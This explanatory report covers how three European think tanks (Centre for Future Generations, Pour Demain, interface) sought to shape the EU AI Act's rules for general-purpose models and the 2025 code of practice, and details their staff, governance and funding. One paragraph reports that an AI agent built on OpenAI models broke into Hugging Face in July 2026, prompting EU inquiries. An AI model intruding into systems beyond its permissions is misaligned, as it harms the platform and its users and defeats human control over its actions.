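# The Centre for Future Generations, Pour Demain and interface in European AI policy

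## What rules and drafting process did the three groups try to influence?

The Centre for Future Generations, Pour Demain and interface are small policy organisations that try to shape how the European Union regulates the most capable AI models. The Centre for Future Generations is a think tank in Brussels, and Pour Demain works in Switzerland and Brussels. The Berlin think tank interface was called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung until 2024. The two most important texts for judging what the three achieved are the EU's AI Act, a regulation in force since 1 August 2024, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which independent experts delivered to the European Commission on 10 July 2025.

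### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI. It bans a few practices and puts conditions on systems it classes as high-risk. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude. Farrell and Emborg (2025) give one of the fullest short accounts of that chapter, though they were interested parties. When they wrote it, Jimmy Farrell was co-lead of EU AI policy at Pour Demain and Tekla Emborg was a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

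The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. As a rule of thumb, Commission guidelines say a model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The definition takes precedence over this rule of thumb, so a model that only sharpens images is outside the chapter even if its training took 10^24 operations.

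Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need about its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

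Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation as examples. The Act identifies these models with a compute threshold, presuming that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for general-purpose models. The provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. interface has criticised the threshold. In August 2025 Farrell and Emborg reported an estimate that 11 providers worldwide had models above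 it, and that number has probably risen after more than a year of larger training runs.

A company that adapts someone else's model can come under the same rules, though the threshold is high. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of a new model if its changes take more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations of further training.

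In addition to the general duties, a provider of a model with systemic risk must run state-of-the-art evaluations of the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and any corrective measures, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, supervises all of this. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, require a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, which includes the largest developers.

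### Why the Act needed a code

A legal duty to carry out "state of the art" evaluations does not specify which tests to run. EU product law usually leaves that detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the AI Act as a product-safety law that relies heavily on these standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities start by assuming that it complies.

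No such standards existed for general-purpose models. Farrell and Emborg note that the European process often takes up to three years, and longer for technical subjects or where the drafters coordinate with international bodies. As of August 2025, the Commission had not yet drafted the request that would start the process. The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but Farrell and Emborg expected no standards before August 2027. Article 56 of the Act therefore provided for a code of practice to fill the gap.

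The code is voluntary. A provider that signs it can show compliance with the Act by following it, and the Commission then focuses on checking whether the provider does so. The Commission may also count a signatory's commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show by other means that it meets them, and it can expect more requests for information. Signing gives a provider less protection than following a harmonised standard would, because the code carries no presumption of conformity.

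The final text has three chapters and 12 commitments. The chapters on transparency and copyright each contain one commitment and apply to all providers. The other ten are in the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk and bore most directly on the most capable models. Before releasing a model, a signatory must write a safety and security framework that sets out what triggers an evaluation and how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must apply these criteria before going ahead with development or release, and send the AI Office a report on the model before release. It must also protect whistleblowers and keep its risk records for at least ten years. How far independent assessors should review a provider's work became a point of dispute during the drafting.

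### Who wrote the code, and how

The AI Office organised the process, and 13 independent experts (five chairs and eight vice-chairs) wrote the text. The Office chose them from applicants for their expertise, availability and lack of financial interests. They divided the subject among four working groups and worked unpaid, with support from a group of consultancies that included the French firm Wavestone.

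| Working group | Subject | Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert |
| 2 | Identifying and assessing systemic risk, including evaluations | Matthias Samwald |
| 3 | Technical measures to reduce systemic risk, including cybersecurity | Yoshua Bengio |
| 4 | Risk management and governance inside the provider | Marietje Schaake |

According to the affiliations that Farrell and Emborg list, none of the 13 worked for the Centre for Future Generations, Pour Demain or interface, so any influence the three groups had on the wording had to come through drafters who worked elsewhere.

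Almost any organisation with a stake in the subject could apply to take part. On 30 July 2024 the European Commission (2024) invited model providers, other companies, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics to apply by 25 August, and also opened a public consultation. The Commission received almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September 2024, which *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2024) describes as a working meeting for registered stakeholders only. Representatives of the member states and observers from public bodies outside the EU also followed the work.

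Three rounds of drafting followed. In each, the chairs published a text, the working groups met online to discuss it, and participants sent in written comments. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) gave participants until 28 November to respond. The second came out on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January 2025, so much of the reading time fell over Christmas and New Year. These deadlines were harder to meet for a think tank with a few people working on AI than for a large company with a legal department, because each draft was long and technical and spanned four working groups.

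The third draft, dated 11 March 2025, was the last one open for comment. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), it contained 16 commitments on safety and security, and participants had until 30 March to comment. The final code has ten such commitments. Its duties are not necessarily weaker, since the chairs could have merged several commitments into one, and only a comparison of the wording can show what they dropped.

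The Commission had planned to finish the code in April 2025, and then in May. The chairs presented it at a closing session on 3 July, and the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

A participating organisation could join any of the four working groups, with one representative in each, so a small think tank had the same single seat in a group as Google or Microsoft. Representatives could comment during meetings or in writing afterwards, but the call for participants offered them no vote on the text and no role in drafting it. The chairs were to synthesise the input they received, and they decided what to keep. Model providers also had a series of workshops with the chairs, and civil society complained about this extra access.

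These arrangements make influence hard to trace. When a group asked for a clause that later appeared, it may have persuaded the chairs. The clause could equally have appeared because many other participants asked for it, or because the chairs already planned to include it.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, had to judge whether the code was adequate, and they confirmed that it was. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported the decision on 1 August 2025. It also reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

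Most of the leading Western developers signed the code. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter and must meet the transparency and copyright duties another way. Meta has refused to sign, and none of the major Chinese developers is on the list. The Act still applies to these companies if they offer their models in the EU.

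The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as planned, though providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Office had spent the preceding year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, and Wilson Sonsini notes that these remain its preferred first step. But on 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU.

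In July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and other incidents followed. After these incidents, the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies, and adds that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their safety and security practices. The Commission was still collecting facts at that point and was not yet close to ordering a company to change a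 model or fining it.

Staff numbers may limit how much further the AI Office goes. According to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the office had 145 people, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. In mid-2025, academics, civil society organisations and some of the experts behind the code called for almost three times the staff then working in those two units.

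The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act dated 8 July 2026, left most of this unchanged. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. It did not change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that deal with these models do not mention the compute threshold, but they explain two smaller changes. First, the Commission has lost its power to give a code general validity across the EU through an implementing act, a binding measure that it can adopt without new legislation. Parliament and Council judged that power unnecessary for a document of "limited legal effect", and providers can still rely on a code that has passed the adequacy assessment. Second, the AI Office, which already had sole charge of AI systems whose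 provider had also developed the underlying model, now also has sole charge, with some exceptions, where the system and the model come from different companies in the same corporate group.

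## Who founded the three groups, and who works for them?

The three groups differ widely in age and in how much they publish about themselves. interface dates from 2008. The Centre for Future Generations hired its first staff in 2022, and Pour Demain was publishing on AI by that year. In the negotiations over the code of practice, they could offer knowledge of AI, experience of EU lawmaking and personal contacts, all of which depended on a small number of people.

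### The Centre for Future Generations

Steven Schuurman, a technology entrepreneur, and Laurens de Groot, a social entrepreneur, had the idea for the Centre for Future Generations in 2021. According to its history in *Our mission*, the centre recruited its first team and opened an office in Rotterdam in 2022, then set up its headquarters in Brussels in 2023. It was then called the International Center for Future Generations, or ICFG. The European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference in Austria, still used that name in its 2024 speaker profile, *Max Reddel*. The centre had dropped "International" by the time a new chief executive arrived in March 2025.

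The Centre for Future Generations consists of two legal bodies, according to its *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025). The parent is a Dutch foundation in 's-Hertogenbosch. Such a foundation has no members or shareholders, and its board appoints and dismisses board members. A Belgian non-profit association, set up in May 2023, employs the staff in Brussels and receives its money from the foundation.

In November 2025 the foundation's board had three members with equal votes: Schuurman as chair, Cressida Pollock as secretary and Ian Goldin as treasurer. The foundation's Brussels arm, a Belgian association, had a board of only two: de Groot and the foundation itself, which Schuurman represented. The two founders therefore ran the Brussels arm together, although Schuurman's colleagues could outvote him on the foundation's board. The chief executive runs daily operations and can commit the foundation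 to up to €50,000 without a board member's signature.

The foundation has Dutch charitable status, so it must publish its accounts, its policy plan and the names of its board members. This is one reason so much information about the centre is available.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Board director* describes Goldin as a professor who works on technology, development and globalisation, and Pollock as an adviser on climate change and sustainable economic systems. Neither is an AI specialist. De Groot had joined them on the foundation's board by July 2026. The centre has since announced a fifth member, who spent 30 years at the OECD and the European Commission.

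Thomas Lingard, the centre's chief executive, came from Unilever, the consumer-goods company, where he was global head of sustainability. Most of his career has been in environmental policy. According to the centre's staff profile, *Thomas Lingard*, he spent two years as deputy director of Green Alliance, a British think tank, and sits on the boards of two climate organisations. He has some training in AI policy, having joined the first cohort of the University of Cambridge's master's course in AI ethics and society in 2021. He took over in March 2025, when the third draft of the code appeared, so he led the centre only for the last part of the drafting.

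Much of the leadership is even newer than Lingard. The Centre for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a chief finance and operations officer, Britte de Herdt, who started in March 2026, and a chief impact officer, Lara Natale, who started in June. Velislava Petrova left the post of chief programme officer in May. Only Lingard and Rowan Emslie, the chief communications officer, remain from the 2025 executive team.

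The Centre for Future Generations had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff in 2025, which is large for a young think tank, but only some of them worked on AI. Others covered biotechnology, neurotechnology (devices that read or stimulate the brain) and climate interventions, such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. The total also included management, communications, finance and a unit for short experimental projects. On its *Advanced AI* page, the centre named eight people who worked on that subject, including one senior fellow.

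Max Reddel directed this team. He joined in November 2022, during the organisation's first year, and later rose from researcher to head of the programme. Before joining, he worked on "deep uncertainty" at the Odyssean Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks. Deep uncertainty covers decisions for which experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the possible outcomes. Earlier, according to his staff profile, *Max Reddel*, he was chief communications officer of the Giordano-Bruno-Foundation Switzerland, which worked on extreme poverty, animal welfare and institutional decision-making.

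His colleague David Janků founded and led Effective Thesis, a nonprofit that helps students choose research topics with a large social benefit. The Centre for Future Generations notes in *David Janků* that he also evaluated the effects of research funding programmes at the Czech Science Foundation. That experience is relevant to the centre's best-known proposal, a CERN for AI, which would raise many of the same questions about how to spend public research money. Neither Reddel nor Janků joined the centre from an EU institution or an AI developer.

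### The AI team's move to Arq

On 4 November 2025, the board of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) approved a policy plan that put advanced AI first among its programmes for 2026. About seven months later, at least half of the AI team worked elsewhere. The centre announced in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* that its board had decided to move its existing AI work into a new foundation, Arq. Reddel would lead Arq, which would be financially and operationally independent of the centre.

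The statement is undated, but the split probably took place in the first five months of 2026. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, December 2025) still listed the centre as the affiliation of four of its AI staff, including Reddel. By 2 June 2026 Janků was at Arq, according to *Future-Proofing Europe*, an event notice by the Brussels AGI Collective, a discussion group on advanced AI.

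The centre gave two reasons. The first was that preparation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, had gone from "a niche concern to a mainstream priority" in the European institutions. The second was that a field changing so fast deserved its own organisation. Both are plausible, and the pace of AI in 2026 supports the second. But they better explain why a separate body might be useful than why the centre gave up its first-listed programme so soon after planning a year of work for it. Money may have played a part, since the centre was covering some of its spending from reserves and wanted to keep its size stable, but it did not give that as a reason in its statement.

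Four of the eight people on the centre's AI page had moved to Arq by June 2026. The current employers of the other four are unconfirmed.

| Person | Role on the centre's AI team | Role at Arq |
|---|---|---|
| Max Reddel | Director | Head of the foundation |
| Daan Juijn | Researcher, computational governance | Director of research |
| Alex Petropoulos | Analyst, policy | Chief of staff |
| David Janků | Researcher | On the staff, exact role unconfirmed |
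| Bálint Pataki | Senior researcher, policy | Unconfirmed |
| Bengüsu Özcan | Researcher | Unconfirmed |
| Eva Behrens | Researcher, policy | Unconfirmed |
| Aaron Maniam | Senior fellow | Unconfirmed |

The centre's statement on the spin-out includes AI among the technologies it will go on covering, and the annual report that Lingard signed in July 2026 still presents advanced AI as one of four programmes. It's hard to tell whether that programme has a new team or is listed only because it ran during the year under review. Two projects in the report suggest what the centre's AI work could look like without the people who left. The Enforcement Tracker follows how the EU applies its digital laws, including the AI Act, and Tech & the Planet looks at how Europe can power its data centres without prolonging its reliance on fossil fuels. Neither is mainly about the safety of the most capable models.

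Arq is a Brussels think tank. Its staff write in Europe 2031's *About* (2026) that it wants to prepare Europe for transformative AI. This term means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Besides continuing the work it inherited, Arq was to study how ready public institutions are for advanced AI and how well society could withstand the disruption.

Europe 2031, the first project to bring Arq wide notice, was only partly Arq's own. It is an 18,000-word story, published on 11 June 2026, about a continent that reacts too slowly to AI and loses its ability to shape events. Juijn and Petropoulos were two of its seven main authors, alongside academics, an investor and researchers from other think tanks. All of them took part in a personal capacity and mostly in their free time, and Arq paid for things like the website and translation. But Science|Business' *Europe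 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026) introduced Juijn as Arq's director of research and quoted him at length on EU policy, so readers could easily take Europe 2031 for Arq's position.

The split also makes it harder to attribute work to one group or the other. Janků was the lead author of a report published by the centre, but by the time he presented it at the Brussels AGI Collective's event in June, he worked for Arq. The centre also published older papers by Reddel and Juijn, who now work for Arq too. It can fairly claim the proposals it published during the code negotiations as part of its record, but the expertise behind many of them is now at Arq. An official who wants to discuss a CERN for AI with the people who designed it would have to go to Arq.

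### interface

interface began as Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, which means roughly "New Responsibility Foundation". The organisation came into being after the financial crisis of 2008, out of a conviction that government, business, academia and civil society had to work together on the large problems of the time. Technology was not yet its main subject. In *Tech analysis and policy ideas for Europe*, interface dates the change to 2015, when it saw a gap in the German market for a think tank on information technology. Elsewhere interface traces this work to 2014. The names of the original founders are unconfirmed.

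For roughly its first decade as a technology think tank, the group wrote mainly for German policymakers. Its researchers then began to work on European rules for AI, online platforms, cybersecurity, surveillance and semiconductors. In 2024 the group changed its name, saying that the new one reflected its international focus and that foreigners could pronounce it.

The headquarters remain in Berlin, but by July 2025 the group had new colleagues in Paris, Brussels and Vienna, according to interface's *Our Top Summer Picks and Latest Activities* (2025). The group changed its name in the year that the AI Act came into force and work on the code began. It had long experience of Berlin but was still building up its presence in other capitals while the code was being drafted.

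Under German law, interface is a registered association, the usual form for a club or nonprofit with members, although its old name included the word *Stiftung* ("foundation"). Its members are four individuals and five organisations, including acatech (the German academy of engineering), the German Olympic sports confederation and the executive-search firm Egon Zehnder. This mixture probably reflects the founding idea of bringing different parts of society together. The members and the managing board share responsibility for the association's development, whereas the Centre for Future Generations answers to a board that chooses its own successors. Anna Wohlfarth, the executive director, is the only person listed on interface's managing board.

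A separate advisory board has ten members. Several are academics. Others include Wolfgang Rohe of Stiftung Mercator and Ben Scott of Luminate, both philanthropic organisations, and Klaus Landefeld of eco, the German internet industry's association. An industry representative therefore has a formal advisory role in a group that comments on the regulation of technology companies. No developer of leading AI models is among the members or advisers.

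To partly make up for its small teams, interface assembles a temporary network of outside experts for each problem and tests its proposals on them in workshops. The experts come from companies, universities, NGOs and government, and interface says it values skills over seniority in choosing them. It also has its own technologists who collect data where little research exists. In July 2025, for instance, Siddhi Pal and Catherine Schneider of interface and Laura Nurski of CEPS, a Brussels think tank, published an analysis of 1.6 million LinkedIn profiles from 31 countries to find out where Europe lacks AI skills.

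This method helps in a technical negotiation such as the one over the code, because a researcher can draw on people who have built or tested models. It also makes authorship less clear, because when a proposal is developed in a workshop with company staff and officials, some of the people who later receive it may have helped to write it.

At least four people worked on AI at interface in the summer of 2025. Pal and Schneider studied the labour market. Lisa Soder, a senior policy researcher, and Nicole Lemke, who specialised in AI assessment and oversight, did the work closest to the rules for general-purpose models. Soder and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative were about to host a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Think-tank researchers seldom organise events at such conferences, so this suggests she had some standing among technical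 researchers as well as in policy circles.

Soder appears to have left interface within months. The December 2025 paper on AGI that she wrote with Negele and colleagues lists her under Stanford University and the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, part of the American research organisation RAND, but not under interface. Losing one of two specialists in model regulation is a serious setback for a team of this size.

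It is unclear who runs interface's AI work as a whole. In 2025, Sven Herpig had the title of lead in its cybersecurity programme and Thorsten Wetzling had it in digital rights, while the AI staff were all senior researchers or analysts. In a note on the Politico article *The AI doom list is long. The political answers are still short*, interface calls Pal its lead researcher for AI and labour markets. That title covers jobs and skills, and doesn't make her responsible for work on the AI Act.

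### Pour Demain

Much less is on record about Pour Demain. Its founding year, founders, legal form, office addresses, size and director's name are all unconfirmed.

The earliest firm evidence of Pour Demain's work is from 2022, when David Marti and Luca Schaufelberger wrote a white paper for it on monitoring AI. On 14 November that year, they published an article on the subject in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, a leading Swiss newspaper. *David Marti*, an author profile by the Swiss legal publisher Weblaw, lists both. In 2023 Pour Demain published a study of AI in Switzerland's critical infrastructure by Marti, Tobias Häberli, Nicolas Zahn and Patrick Stadler, but that doesn't establish that all four worked there.

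The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs expert groups on AI, calls Pour Demain a Swiss think tank in its profile *David Marti*, while Weblaw calls it a European one. The simplest explanation is that the group started by working on Swiss politics and later expanded to Brussels. The subjects of its early papers fit that order but don't prove it.

Marti leads the group's AI policy work. He has a background in physics, data science and technology policy, and previously worked for the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment and a renewable energy company. In July 2024 he published an article in a Swiss law journal on the origins and content of the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty that countries outside the EU can also join.

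Jimmy Farrell, whose account of the rules for general-purpose models appeared earlier, has run the Brussels side of this work. According to the OECD's *Jimmy Farrell*, he worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of the European Parliament's internal market committee before he joined Pour Demain. He has also worked closely with companies on digital and financial technology policy at a public affairs consultancy in the EU. He has degrees in economics and public policy from Erasmus University Rotterdam. On paper, Marti's technical background and Farrell's knowledge of the EU's legislative process complement each other well.

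Marti has also belonged to the OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability, and Farrell to the one on AI incidents. These seats give a very small organisation regular contact with officials and company representatives from many countries. The OECD classes Marti under "business" and Farrell under "civil society", although they represent the same think tank, so its labels don't reliably show what kind of organisation Pour Demain is.

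### Moves between the groups and the institutions

Farrell's career is the clearest example of a move from an EU institution to one of the three groups. The internal market committee was one of two that led the Parliament's work on the AI Act. A committee's secretariat serves members from all parties by organising meetings, preparing documents and helping to turn political agreements into legal text. Someone who has worked there is likely to know why certain provisions are worded as they are and who handled them, which is useful to a small organisation commenting on the code.

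The advantage had limits. Farrell's OECD profile doesn't give the dates or rank of his post, so he could have been a trainee or an experienced adviser, and it doesn't specify which parts of the Act he worked on. His contacts would also have been mainly in the Parliament, whereas the AI Office belongs to the Commission. His time in consultancy also gave him experience of how companies lobby on digital rules. His career shows that Pour Demain had someone who understood the process from the inside, but not that anyone in the process gave his comments more weight because of his former job.

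The Centre for Future Generations has a former Commission official on its board, but in July 2026, a year after the code was published, it was still preparing to announce the appointment. The new member may help the centre reach senior officials in future, but could not have done so as a board member while the code was being drafted.

The groups have several other links to each other, often through RAND. Four of the eleven people who wrote the December 2025 paper on AGI were staff of the Centre for Future Generations, and three, including Soder, gave RAND as an affiliation. The centre and Pour Demain also wrote a briefing, *Priorities to uphold European biosecurity in 2025*, with RAND Europe, the Pandemic Action Network and IBBIS, which works on biotechnology safety.

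Collaboration of this kind is normal in a field with few specialists, and it isn't improper. But if two of the groups asked for the same change to the code, they may have worked out their position together or taken it from the same colleagues. An official who received both comments could have mistaken one argument for two independent ones.

Moves between interface and the AI Office would matter most for the code, but two possible cases are still unconfirmed. Sabrina Küspert may have gone from Stiftung Neue Verantwortung to the AI Office, and Ema Prović may have been an officer at the AI Office when she co-wrote a policy brief for interface.

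If Küspert did make that move, the Office hired someone who knew the think tank's arguments well. The move alone would not show whether she worked on the code, whether she still agreed with her former employer, or whether the independent chairs followed her advice. The Office may also have wanted her for her knowledge of AI, which she could have gained elsewhere.

As a serving official who co-wrote the brief, Prović may have taken interface's ideas back to the Office, brought the Office's thinking into the brief, or both. Any resemblance between the brief and the code would therefore be weak evidence that interface had persuaded anyone. A stronger case would need the dates of both officials' posts, a description of their duties, and a passage in the code that is closer to an earlier interface proposal than to other participants' comments.

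## Who pays for them, and are they independent of their funders?

Neither the Centre for Future Generations nor interface names a developer of leading AI models among its donors. Both are funded mainly by grants from private foundations. The centre spent about three times as much in 2025 as interface did in 2024. Pour Demain's income, spending and donors are unconfirmed.

| | Centre for Future Generations | interface | Pour Demain |
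|---|---|---|---|
| Year of latest confirmed accounts | 2025 | 2024 | None confirmed |
| Income | €5.58 million | €1.86 million as stated, though the listed grants, donations and fees add up to €2.72 million | Unconfirmed |
| Spending | €7.28 million | €2.31 million or €2.51 million (interface gives both) | Unconfirmed |
| List of donors | Names without amounts | Names with amounts | Unconfirmed |
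| Largest donor | Probably the Dreamery Foundation, amount unconfirmed | Hewlett Foundation, €606,000 | Unconfirmed |
| Money earmarked for AI governance | Amount unconfirmed | €32,000 | Unconfirmed |

Both budgets cover the whole organisation, including its work on subjects other than AI, so neither shows how much the group spends on the AI Act.

### The Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations' spending has grown faster than its income. The figures below come from two yearly returns by its Dutch foundation, the *Standaardformulier publicatieplicht Fondswervende instellingen* (2025) and the following year's *Standard form publication requirement Fundraising institutions (ANBI)*.

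| Year | Income | Spending | Result | Reserve at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €2.66 million | €1.96 million | +€0.70 million | €3.88 million |
| 2024 | €3.73 million | €4.80 million | −€1.07 million | €2.82 million |
| 2025 | €5.42 million | €7.12 million | −€1.71 million | €0.46 million |

The annual report puts both income and spending for 2025 about €0.16 million higher, probably because it also includes money that the Belgian association raised and spent itself. The Centre for Future Generations says €3.9 million of the €7.28 million went on salaries and contractors' fees.

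The foundation's 2025 return appears to record €0.94 million under lobbying and advocacy and €4.77 million under gifts. Most of the gifts are probably transfers to the Brussels association, whose staff also do advocacy. The lobbying figure therefore doesn't measure how much the centre spends trying to influence policy, let alone AI policy.

At the end of 2025 the foundation had a reserve of €0.46 million, enough for a little over three weeks of spending at that year's rate, although the Belgian association may hold some money of its own. The reserve fell by about €0.65 million more than the year's loss, and the return doesn't explain the difference.

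In the return for 2024, the board said it wanted the reserve as a buffer while the centre was still hiring, and expected to reduce it significantly over time. The annual report calls the use of reserves in 2025 a planned way to grow "ahead of confirmed income". But the centre has already spent most of the reserve, so it can't do this again. To keep spending at the 2025 level, it would have to raise about €1.7 million a year more than it raised that year. Moving the AI team to Arq should have cut its salary costs, but the centre may also have lost grants that paid for the team's work.

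Two foundations provided the seed funding. One is Dreamery, through which co-founder Steven Schuurman gives money, and the other is Tanka. The Centre for Future Generations' *Funding principles* describes their money as covering "baseline costs for our first five years", and adds that the Powoki Foundation gives general operating support. Seven other donors pay for particular programmes:

- the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund
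- ARIA, a British research funding agency
- the Silicon Valley Community Foundation
- DAFgiving360, with money from the LAD Climate Fund
- the Long Term for Planet and People foundation
- Giving What We Can USA, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities
- ACX Grants, a programme run by the American blogger Scott Alexander

The list gives no amounts, so it is hard to tell major backers from minor ones. It also doesn't identify some of the original donors. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation and DAFgiving360 both manage money for individual donors, who recommend where it should go. The centre names the fund behind the DAFgiving360 grant, but doesn't say whether the money from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation came from individual donors or, if so, who they were.

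ACX Grants gave the Centre for Future Generations $30,000, or €25,613 after fees, for work on its scenarios of how AI could develop. The grant equals about 0.35% of the centre's 2025 spending. Nearly all of it paid 85% of one analyst's salary from January to April 2026. These details are public because the funding platform Manifund publishes applications and reports.

The centre does not accept what it calls "primary funding" from governments or corporations, but it doesn't define the term. Since June 2025, ARIA, a British state agency, has paid for a project in which the centre, the University of Leeds and the OECD study how governments could regulate attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The UK government funds ARIA, according to *ARIA*, a paper by ETC Group, an environmental campaign group that opposes the agency's climate work.

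If "primary" means the largest part of the budget, the ARIA grant almost certainly complies with the rule, and the centre openly seeks money from research agencies and public institutions. But the rule would then also allow a grant from an AI company, as long as the company wasn't the centre's main donor. ARIA also funds experiments with the technology whose regulation the centre's climate programme is studying, which raises a more specific question about that programme's independence. The grant has no obvious bearing on the centre's AI work.

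The centre also refuses money from political parties and from groups that exist to promote party interests. It discloses that Dreamery has backed pro-climate and pro-European parties in the Netherlands, Germany and at European level. This doesn't break the centre's rule, because Dreamery is a foundation and not a party, but a politician from a rival party might still hesitate to call the centre non-partisan.

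### The end of the seed money, and Arq

The centre does not say when its five years of seed funding began. The funding has probably ended if it began in 2021, when the founders had the idea, but it runs into 2027 if it began with the first staff in 2022.

In either case the centre's problem is harder than the total suggests, because just under half of its spending in 2025 went on core costs such as management, finance, communications and the office, and programme donors usually want to pay for projects. Apart from the two seed funders, Powoki is the only foundation the centre names as giving general support. Dreamery and Tanka could renew their grants, but that would prolong the centre's dependence on its founder's money.

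In November 2025, the board of the Centre for Future Generations approved a policy plan with the long-term aim that no donor should provide most of the centre's annual income. The centre warned that this "may take time". The wording suggests that one donor provided most of its income then. Dreamery is the most likely candidate, although the centre has not confirmed this.

Arq's current funders are unconfirmed. The Centre for Future Generations named none when it announced the move. *Europe 2031*, the story that two Arq staff helped to write, gives only indirect evidence. Arq paid some of the story's costs, and according to *Europe 2031* (2026) the project took no money from the AI industry, but this doesn't cover Arq's other work. The story's writers also offered to introduce people with ideas to philanthropic funders, and were already talking to several, but that doesn't mean that any of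 them fund Arq.

Dreamery, Tanka, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund or a new donor could be paying for Arq. Arq's funding matters because the centre's donor list may no longer show much about who supports the people behind its best-known AI proposals.

### interface

interface publishes more about individual donors. For 2024, interface's *Financial Transparency* lists 27 funders, with the amount from each and the programme it supported. It also labels the money as restricted, designated or unrestricted. Its accounts for 2025 should exist by now, since it usually completes its audit in the second quarter of the following year, but their contents are unconfirmed.

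Of a stated income of €1,856,207 in 2024, 72% came from charitable foundations, 19% from public grants, 5% from fees, 1% from companies and 3% from other sources. The largest donors on the list were:

| Donor | Amount in 2024 | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| William and Flora Hewlett Foundation (US) | €606,000 | Core costs (€471,000) and cybersecurity (€135,000) |
| Luminate | €350,000 | Core costs |
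| German federal commissioner for culture and media | €346,000 | Online platforms |
| Stiftung Mercator | €305,000 | Online platforms, semiconductors, data science |
| Coefficient Giving | €219,000 | Data science, semiconductors, core costs |

Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a large donor to AI safety work. It earmarked none of its €219,000 for AI governance. interface lists only one grant under that heading, €32,000 from the Carl Zeiss Stiftung, the foundation that owns the German optics company Zeiss. interface also mentions AI among the subjects that Mercator supported, but its itemised entry for the Mercator grant does not mention it.

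interface could spend more on AI governance than these figures indicate. Donors gave it €1.25 million without restrictions, about 46% of the €2.72 million in listed grants, donations and fees. It could use that money, including the part from Coefficient Giving, to pay AI researchers.

However, the list doesn't match the stated totals. The individual foundation grants add up to €1.99 million rather than €1.35 million, public grants to €456,000 rather than €350,000, fees to €241,000 rather than €88,000, and corporate donations to €35,000 rather than €25,000. There is an asterisk next to the income total, but interface provides no note for it.

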